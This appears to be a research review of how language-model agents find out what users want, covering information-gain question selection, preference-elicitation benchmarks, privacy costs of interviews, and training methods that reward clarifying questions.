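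Those interviews covered people's values, fears and ways of coping in general. They helped the model guess personality types, but knowing that someone values loyalty isn't enough to tell whether they would report a friend. GATE's interviews about stealing bread led to better predictions than no interview, perhaps because the test was also about stealing bread. If so, an agent that will write a manager's quarterly reports should ask her what was wrong with the last one rather than ask about her personality.

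### Simulated people

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could play the person being interviewed, giving it short descriptions to act out. For articles, one described a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For the bread question, GPT-4 might play someone who follows Kant's ethics, and for emails it had an exact pattern that addresses must match.

The methods that worked well on simulated people generally worked well on real ones too for articles and emails, but not for the moral question about bread. A single line about Kant may be too tidy a description of anyone's moral views. These results give some reason to trust simulated users in tests about shopping or travel, and to be wary of them in tests about values.

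### How much do newer models find out?

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as travel agents. A simulated traveller described the trip but not their preferences. When the model asked about the right subject, the traveller hinted at a preference. Someone who wanted a direct flight, for example, might say they kept a tight schedule. If the model stayed off topic for too long, the traveller volunteered a preference.

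The best interviewer, Claude Sonnet 4, uncovered 26% of the traveller's preferences by asking and 34% in total. On average, the models' choices met all of the preferences only about 20% of the time. GPT-4o's choices scored highest although it had uncovered only 27% of the preferences, so a good interviewer doesn't always make good use of the answers. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because the models often repeated themselves or drifted.

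The main difficulty seems to be finding out what users want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models' success rates at writing personalised summaries were often nearly 100% when simulated users volunteered their preferences.

*AcCoRD* (2026) builds partly on UserBench and adds online shopping. It also adds preferences that nobody can satisfy, so that the agent has to negotiate, and preferences that the user forms only when the agent mentions an option, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied everything a user wanted less than 30% of the time. Its average scores for each kind of preference, out of 1, were:

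| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed on hearing about an option | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The first two rows measure whether the result suited the user, not whether the agent asked, so their large apparent improvement on UserBench may not come from better questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, and it still scored 0.71 on firm preferences. Some of those preferences must be easy to guess or to satisfy by luck. Prompting the models to consider what they didn't know about the user brought no consistent gain, and the weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns.

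Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that questions alone can't uncover every preference. A shopper can say how much she will pay, but she may need to see a few necklines before she knows which she likes, and to hear an explanation before she can choose between two fabrics. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

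The researchers then built simulated shoppers that worked this way, for clothes, films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the shopper to the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference at the start, but only 27.6% when it had up to five turns to find them out. No model uncovered more than 54% of the preferences. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none offered explanations unprompted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly.

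Newer models weren't necessarily better interviewers. GPT-4.1-mini, the oldest and one of the smallest of the five, uncovered the most preferences in all three categories. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching the catalogue instead. That spares the user some trouble, but searching is of little use without enough information about what the user wants. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised the share of preferences it uncovered from 44% to 61%, so better descriptions would help even if the questions stayed the same.

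The simulated shoppers may be harder to interview than real people. Saracay and colleagues used past purchases to determine which features a shopper could answer questions about. As a result, none of the simulated clothes shoppers could say whether they wanted something waterproof until they had seen an example, though most real customers presumably could.

### The privacy cost

An interview that reveals more of someone's preferences also reveals more about the person. Li and colleagues warn that even a little information can be enough to predict other personal characteristics. Removing names may not be enough to protect people's identities. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), language models searched the web for the people behind 1,250 anonymised interviews conducted by an AI. The models found 43 apparent matches (3.4%), though the researchers had no list of true identities to check them against.

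People also tend to tell chatbots more than they need to. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some participants could then edit their transcripts with a tool that flagged identifying details and suggested vaguer wording, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". Editing with the tool removed many of these details without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. People who edited without it sometimes added new personal information. The same approach should suit an article recommender, which doesn't need a reader's name or employer, but an assistant that books flights needs some identifying details.

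## How does a model pick the most informative question?

Unlike GATE's interviewer, several later systems calculate which question would be most informative. They list what the user might want, predict the answers to several possible questions, and ask the one that should remove the most uncertainty.

### Measuring information in bits

The entropy formula that measures disagreement between drafts can also measure an agent's uncertainty about the user's intent, with p as the probability P(i) of each intent i. If the agent considers the four quarterly reports (fiscal or calendar, for the board or for the manager's team) equally likely, the entropy H(intent) is 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no answers needed to single out one report.

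Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy that the answer to a question will bring:

EIG(q) = H(intent) − Σₐ P(a | q) · H(intent | a)

P(a | q) is the probability of answer a, and H(intent | a) is the entropy that remains after hearing it.

"Is this for the board?" splits the four reports two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely reports, or 1 bit of entropy, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you want the fiscal report for the board?" splits them one and three. A yes has a 25% chance and would identify the report. A no would leave three equally likely reports, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question gains only 0.81 bits.

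Both figures assume that she answers correctly. Suppose she answers the board question correctly only 80% of the time, perhaps because she isn't sure whether the finance committee counts as the board. A yes then raises the probability of each board report from 25% to 40% and lowers that of each team report to 10%. The entropy falls only to 1.72 bits, so the even split gains 0.28 bits. The uneven question would be better if she could answer it reliably.

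The calculation ignores how much the answer would improve the report, which is what the value of information measures.

### The procedure

A language model can supply everything the formula needs:

1. The model lists possible intents that fit the conversation so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer.
4. A program uses these predictions to calculate each question's expected information gain.
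5. The system asks the question with the highest score.
6. It updates the intents to fit the answer and starts again.

Four papers describe systems that work this way: *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) and *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025). The systems differ mainly in what they treat as an intent and how they update.

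| System | What an intent is | What happens after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | An item on a list, such as a disease | The system removes items that don't fit |
| OPEN (Handa and colleagues) | A set of weights for how much someone likes each of ten features | Weights that made the answer likely become more probable |
| Active Task Disambiguation | A complete solution, such as a program | The model writes new solutions, and the system keeps those that fit every answer |
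| BED-LLM | Anything the model can describe, from an animal to someone's taste in films | Intents that still fit stay, and the model adds new ones |

### Halving a list

Uncertainty of Thoughts has a language model divide its list of possibilities, for each candidate question, into those that would lead to a yes and those that would lead to a no. It treats all possibilities as equally likely, so it favours questions that halve the list. It also simulates up to three questions ahead and adds up the information gains along each branch.

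Hu and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis and fault-finding in devices, with GPT-4 answering in place of a person. The table shows success rates when GPT-4 also asked the questions. "Direct" means simply prompting it to ask. In the last two columns, the questioner had the full list of possible items from the start.

| Task | Direct, no list | Uncertainty of Thoughts, no list | Direct, full list | Uncertainty of Thoughts, full list |
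|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 111 common items | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| 20 Questions, 1,854 items | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Fault-finding, 153 faults | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

The method raised success rates across five models by an average of 38.1% in relative terms. But in the five-disease task, having the list of possible diseases helped far more than choosing better questions. Someone would have to write such a list for a system that asks about quarterly reports.

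Prompting a model to look for questions that halve the possibilities can also provide part of the benefit. One baseline combined this advice with a search through a tree of questions. With the full list, it found 60.3% of the faults, and the explicit calculation added only 7 points. In 20 Questions with common items, however, this baseline did worse than direct prompting.

### Weighing preferences

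People like many kinds of news to different degrees, so a list of separate items is a poor model of their taste. OPEN first has GPT-4 name ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. It then creates many "personas", each with its own weight for every feature. Each question asks the user to choose between two kinds of article, A and B, with two features each. A persona's score for an article is the sum of its weights for the article's features. The formula used for reward models turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the persona would choose A. With ten features there are 990 possible comparisons. OPEN picks the most informative one, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two sample articles. After the user answers, personas with a higher probability of making the same choice count for more, but one surprising choice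 doesn't rule out any persona.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on real people, about 40 per condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of any alternative, including GPT-4 asking open questions or writing its own comparisons.

OPEN's questions may not be the main reason for its results. GPT-4 predicted people's choices much better from answers to its own open questions than from answers to OPEN's comparisons. OPEN did better only when it also used the feature weights it had learned to make the predictions, and it can't learn those weights from free-text answers. The weights also predicted people's choices better than people's own rankings of the features did.

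### Running programs to get the answers

Active Task Disambiguation treats each possible solution as an intent. If a user asks for a program, the model writes several that fit the request so far. It can then ask the user about a test case, such as what the program should output for a certain input. The system runs each program to get its answer, so the model doesn't have to guess. CONTRA also compares programs by their outputs, but does so to filter out needless questions.

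Kobalczyk and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of possible answers, the best question splits the solutions into equal groups. The proof assumes that all solutions are equally likely and that each solution determines the answer to the question. They suspect that models need help choosing questions because clarifying questions are rare in their training text, so models may be better at writing solutions than at asking about them.

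The first test was a ten-round version of 20 Questions with 15 animals and five games per animal. At each turn, the system compared five questions using a sample of 20 animals. This worked better than asking the model for one question or asking it to choose the best of its own five. It also worked clearly better than using the model's own probabilities for the animals, which apparently favoured some animals too strongly.

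On two programming benchmarks, four questions chosen this way led to more correct programs than four questions straight from the model. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, so a current model may gain less than the ones tested, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.

### BED-LLM: checking the list and doubting the answer

BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much their results should reveal. BED-LLM treats each question as an experiment, and two of its design choices matter a lot.

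BED-LLM checks every intent against all the earlier answers, because models often suggest intents that the conversation has ruled out, even when they have the conversation as input. In one game, the earlier answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's list included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. For each person listed, BED-LLM has the model estimate the probability of each earlier answer if that person were the correct one. It drops anyone for whom any answer has a probability below 20% and treats the remaining people as equally likely.

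BED-LLM also allows for the possibility that people with the same intent give different answers. Expected information gain has a second form, which always gives the same result:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σᵢ P(i) · H(answer | i)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the system knew the intent. In the example where the manager is right 80% of the time, these are 1 bit and 0.72 bits, so the difference is again 0.28 bits.

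If each intent i determines the answer, every H(answer | i) is zero and only H(answer) remains. Uncertainty of Thoughts and Active Task Disambiguation both make this assumption, so they score a question only by how unpredictable its answer is.

The simplified score, which leaves out the second term, can favour irrelevant questions. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a system meant to learn someone's taste in films that asks about their favourite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict, so the simplified score is high. But it would be just as hard to predict if the person's taste in films were already known, so the information gain is zero. Including the second term takes no extra calls to the model, because both terms use the same predictions.

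They tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, without giving the system any of the lists. These are the success rates after 20 questions, averaged over six models:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Ask it to reason first | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Split the list evenly | 75% | 52% | 40% |
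| BED-LLM without checking the list | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

Without the check, the calculation was useless because it compared questions using intents that earlier answers had already ruled out. Dropping the second term reduced success by 9 to 20 points. The researchers also gave the model BED-LLM's candidate questions and told it to pick the most informative one. It succeeded with only 50% of the animals, so having good questions to choose from wasn't enough.

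A second test was closer to finding out what a real user wants. It used 200 simulated film fans with tastes based on real people's ratings. The system asked each fan five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the fan then rated. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, but direct prompting was more competitive than in the guessing games. The version without the second term did no better than direct prompting.

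This simulation takes time. With 15 intents and 15 candidate questions, the system needs 225 predictions per turn. Playing the 100 animal games with one large model took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting.

### Paying for the simulation during training

A developer can instead do the calculation during training, so that the finished model writes a good question straight away. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called ASIG, described in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 20 Questions games drawn from 1,000 hidden items. They rewarded each question for its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM. The model also gained 5 points for naming the item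 and lost 1 for each question that didn't.

They then tested the models on animals and plants, which they had left out of training. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both models ran as fast as before training, 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. They did better than BED-LLM on animals but worse on plants.

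The comparison with BED-LLM may be too favourable to ASIG. With the larger model, Hartmann and colleagues' version of BED-LLM did worse on animals than the untrained model. In the original experiments, however, BED-LLM beat direct prompting with every model and raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on animals from 8% to 63%.

It is also unclear how much the information reward contributed. The models rarely made a specific guess before training, and the smaller one guessed much more often afterwards. Since they had to name the item to win, some of the gain could have come from learning to guess. The researchers didn't test the two rewards separately.

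The skill did not carry over much to other tasks either. On the medical benchmark MediQ, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. This is weak evidence that training on 20 Questions makes a model better at interviewing patients.

### Problems with a known right question

A high success rate shows that a system asked useful questions, but not whether any one of them was the best available. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) checks this with problems that each lack one fact needed for the solution. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. The model can solve the problem by asking how many she started with, but asking how many she ate gains 0 bits because the problem already includes that number.

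The model picks a question from a list. The logic problems use rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The planning problems are about stacking blocks, and the starting position of one block may be missing. The maths problems are at primary-school level. The table shows how often three models from 2024 and early 2025 chose a right question. The last row shows the results for an ordinary search program that worked backwards from the goal for up to ten steps.

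| | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

Newer models probably do better. The maths problems were easier partly because they had only 3.5 options on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. The search program's scores give developers good reason to calculate the best question whenever they can write the problem as exact rules, though few everyday requests can be written that way.

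The researchers also checked whether models that can solve a problem can also choose a right question to ask about it. Gemini solved at least one complete version of every logic problem, yet it chose a right question only 37.4% of the time. Guessing would often have been enough to solve one version, because the solutions were true or false and a problem could have several complete versions. The planning problems are a better test, since a solution is a whole sequence of moves, which is harder to guess. On the planning problems Gemini could solve, it chose a right question 53.8% of the time, only slightly more often than on the full set.

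### Missing intents and unexpected answers

If the manager wants a summary of the year to date, none of the agent's four reports is right. Two informative questions will still narrow the list to one, and the agent will have high confidence in that wrong report.

Longer lists help only if they are varied. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the replies. BED-LLM therefore asks for a whole list at once and tells the model to vary it. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested a similar instruction on lists of animals, scoring each list by how much 330 varied questions would reveal about it. The instruction raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of 30. BED-LLM also adds new intents at every turn, so an intent missing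 from the first list can still appear later.

The predicted answers may be wrong too. Of the experiments with these four systems and ASIG, only OPEN's used real people. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to real users, because two language models probably agree about whether a walrus is a mammal more often than a manager and her agent agree about what counts as "the board".

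Real people also make mistakes or say "I don't know", and Kobalczyk and colleagues chose not to model either. Crossing items off a list is risky in these cases. Hu and colleagues point out that a patient without a fever may still have Covid, but their method could remove Covid from the list. If the manager answers each of two questions correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the right report will still be on the list after both only 64% of the time.

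### Questions that are hard to answer

An agent could ask the manager, "Do you want either the fiscal report for the board or the calendar report for your team?" This splits the four reports into two pairs, so it scores 1 bit, the same as "Is this for the board?" Most people would have to read the longer question twice, but its score drops only if the model predicts that people will answer it incorrectly.

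Handa and colleagues found that a well-chosen question is less useful when it is badly expressed. One group of participants had to interpret OPEN's comparisons from a list of features, without GPT-4's wording. Predictions for this group were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". With GPT-4's wording, people found OPEN's questions no more demanding than those of the other methods.

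Questions with more possible answers can reveal more but often take more effort. "Which of these four reports do you want?" gains the full 2 bits and is easy enough to answer, but if the choice were among 50 candidate programs, the user would have to read all 50. In the programming tests, asking what a program should output was more informative than asking the user to confirm a suggested output, but it would probably be harder for a person to answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for effort in their formula, but it was the same for every question in their experiments, so it never affected which one the system asked.

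## Why do chat models guess, and how are they trained to ask?

Chat models seldom ask clarifying questions unless prompted to. Researchers most often blame the ratings used in training, where raters pick the better of two responses. Raters can see the value of a complete answer right away, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied and the model has acted on the reply, which raters never see.

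In the earlier example, the manager was better off if the agent asked which quarters she meant, as long as the question was quick to answer. But a rater who judges only the first reply is comparing a finished report with a question, and tends to choose the report. A model trained on thousands of choices like that learns to write the report without asking.

Raters also may not know what the user wanted, because they are judging answers to someone else's request. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that a confident answer to a misread request can therefore look fine to them. The researchers sampled 600 requests from a public collection of chats and had a language model label them. The model classed 142 (24%) as missing something so important that it would be difficult to answer them well. GPT-4 mostly answered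 requests of this kind directly.

### How much of the guessing comes from the ratings?

The chat logs described at the start of this report are a poor test because the chatbots and the human assistants had different conversations. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison. The researchers took 300 conversations between people in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message from the same conversation history.

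In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, whereas GPT-3.5 congratulated her on the responsibility. Overall, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and the model did so in 0.6%. In emotional support, the figures were 3.1% for people and zero for the model.

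The researchers then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the usual two stages and tested it along the way. Training it to imitate example replies had no measurable effect on how closely it matched people in when it chose to ask or acknowledge. Training it on preferences made the match steadily worse. One reason may be that only 13.8% of the preferred replies in the data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

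This is decent evidence for the usual explanation, but a language model supplied those preferences, so the result isn't directly about human raters. Clarifying questions were also too rare to say much about, appearing in 0.5% of Mistral's messages before preference training and 0.9% after it. Follow-up questions, which fell from 20% to 16%, are better evidence.

Ratings are probably not the only cause. Only 12% of samples in the data that Mistral learned to imitate contained any question from the assistant, so it had few examples of asking to learn from. In their 2025 study of chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues add that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because their original training text contains so many examples of instructions being followed.

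That study also introduced RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from real chats. For each request, the correct response is to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up, or do neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the others.

RIFTS probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers chose its requests with a program that predicts what users will do next, but the program was only modestly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.61). One request that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but a list of causes seems a good reply.

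Telling a model to ask questions partly works. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the 28% for people. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but the model's choice of when to ask them matched people's no better than chance.

### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

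In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation run for one more round before rating it. In a simplified version of their example, three people ask, "How long is a football match?" Two mean association football and expect "90 minutes", while the third means American football and expects "60 minutes".

The model proposes several replies. If a reply is a question, a simulated user answers it once for each of the three people, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The reply's score is the share of people who end up with the answer they expected:

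score = (1/k) · Σᵢ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of people, yᵢ is the answer person i expects, ŷᵢ is the answer they get, and match is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.

| First reply | Final answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes." | 90, 90, 90 | 2/3 |
| "Do you mean a professional match?" | 90, 90, 90 | 2/3 |
| "Association or American football?" | 90, 90, 60 | 3/3 |

The last reply wins. The direct answer beats the useless question because ties go to direct answers, which discourages the model from asking needless questions. Training then makes the winning replies more likely and the losing ones less likely.

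The researchers used real Google queries that several annotators had answered, so the different interpretations came from people, although the conversations were not written by people. They compared their ratings with those of an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the expected ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
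|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ask, with single-reply ratings added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ask, with ratings of the final answers added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating clarifying questions by their results added 4 to 6 points over rating them on their own. Rating single replies on their own helped Llama 2, barely helped Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3, as one would expect if raters can't tell which questions are useful.

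The method taught models what to ask much better than when to ask. The models in the last three rows asked a clarifying question for every query. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained versions that could choose whether to ask. These did so for 56–61% of queries and scored only 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 54% of the time, and asking equally often at random would have matched them 52% of the time.

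Asking also raised Llama 3's score on *unambiguous* queries from 31.2 to 42.9, which is odd because those have only one correct answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. However, the simulated user had access to the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it.

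### STaR-GATE: retraining a model on its best questions

Many requests have no short correct answer to check, so *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how probable a well-informed response becomes after the conversation. The name combines GATE, the interview method, with STaR, an earlier technique for training a model on its own successful reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent 110 people, among them Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. GPT-4 also wrote the response that each person should get to a request. When Zara asks how to prepare for a job interview, the ideal response warns her to check her internet connection, since the interview will probably be remote. Training then went as follows:

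1. Mistral 7B, which can't see the description of Zara, holds ten conversations with a simulated Zara, asking up to three questions in each.
2. The program measures how probable the original Mistral finds the ideal response after each conversation, and keeps the best one.
3. It retrains the original model on the questions from the best conversations, together with the model's own final responses.
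4. The retrained model holds new conversations, and the process repeats.

The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[log p₀(gᵢⱼ | tᵢ, sᵢⱼ)]

Here tᵢ is a request, gᵢⱼ is the ideal response to it for person j, sᵢⱼ is the conversation, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigns. Asking Zara where she lives should raise the probability of advice about her internet connection, but asking about her favourite colour shouldn't.

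After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the researchers trained only on the questions in step 3, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses taught it to make up details about users.

Much of the gain behind the 72% seems to have come from learning to use what the user said, rather than from asking better questions. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write responses from the trained model's conversations, they beat the responses it wrote from its own conversations only 57% of the time after two rounds of training, and 50% after three. STaR-GATE also doesn't penalize questions, so it can't teach a model not to ask them when a request is already clear.

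### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores any reply, whether a question, a draft or a suggestion, by how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. A simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation several times, usually for two more turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the results:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + next turns)]

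R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

The first term measures task success by comparing the result with a known solution. The second penalises text that the user has to read or write, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating of engagement from 0 to 1. The second term roughly accounts for the burden of interrupting the user, but it penalises a long answer as much as a long question.

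One of the paper's examples shows the fault in single-reply ratings. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks which splitting method to use. The immediate code scored higher for helpfulness because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since one was wrong and the other contained no code. Only the rating that took later turns into account scored the question clearly higher.

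In simulated tests, the trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of hard maths problems. The same model, when only prompted to ask questions, solved 11.0% and 12.5%. The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative to low starting points like these.

Wu and colleagues then ran a trial with 201 people recruited online. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People using it finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model, or about three minutes in a half-hour session, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted one. They rated their own documents at least 9 out of 10 in 57% of cases, compared with 39% for people using the original model.

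One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The prompted model asked someone the same questions over and over, and CollabLLM also asked one person to repeat information they had already given. The trial required at least eight turns of conversation, which suits an assistant trained for long conversations but meant that someone who wanted a quick draft couldn't stop early.

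After training on code, the model also asked for clarification more often on a reading test, but not very selectively. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### Paying a small model for information

In customer service, an agent's mistakes can change someone's order or booking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch such an agent. After each of the agent's actions, this "clarifier" either asks the user something or stays silent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a question Q with answer A is:

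reward = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here G is a written statement of what the user wants, L is its length in tokens, and x is everything that has happened so far. If a question and its answer raise the typical probability of each token in G from 0.50 to 0.60, the reward is log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18. The reward is 0 if the model stays silent, and it can be negative if a question only adds clutter.

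ASIG, the method that trained models on guessing games, rewards a question for the information it is *expected* to yield, averaged over all possible answers. Here the training program has access to the goal, so it can check whether one actual answer made that goal more probable, which takes far less computation.

The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with vague instructions. The clarifier trained only on shop tasks. These are the averages over five different agents:

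| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier raised success by 3.7 percentage points and added 0.3 steps. A larger, untrained clarifier asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered average success, though it helped one of the five agents. Most of the trained clarifier's gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points. There were only 50 of these tasks, so the increase amounts to fewer than three more completed per run.

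The choice of reward affected how often the agent succeeded. In the weakest setup that Deng and colleagues examined in detail, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of the questions' quality, success fell to 13.2%, so the questions that sounded good evidently weren't the useful ones.

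That agent completed only 18.0% of tasks even with the full instructions. The clarifier therefore recovered nearly all the performance lost to vague instructions, but vagueness caused only a small share of the agent's failures.

### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and what to ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi's models learned what to ask but hardly learned when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward the two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

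The first is for what to ask, and it compares the probability of the correct answer y with and without the user's reply u:

gain = log P(y | conversation with u) − log P(y | conversation without u)

In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that has figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" doubles the probability of the correct figure, its log probability rises by log 2 = 0.69. CIGAsk multiplies this gain by 0.3, so the question gets a reward of 0.21. If the reply merely repeats the request, the reward is about zero.

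The second reward is for the decision to ask. It requires training data in which someone has labelled each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables. An F1 score out of 1 measures answer quality, based on the words each answer shares with the correct one. All the versions below use Qwen2.5-7B.

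| Version | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: always answer | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitating example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |

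In the fourth row, the model never asked a clarifying question, even though the example conversations included them. The last two rows show that the rewards have different effects. The model rarely asked without the reward for deciding, while without the gain reward it still asked but made less use of the replies.

The 26% is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, roughly three out of five of CIGAsk's interruptions were about clear requests. The problem depends on the underlying model, though. With Gemma 2 9B, CIGAsk asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with almost the same answer quality (0.77). A rival method that trains by self-play scored 0.73 on that model, although the two test procedures differed.

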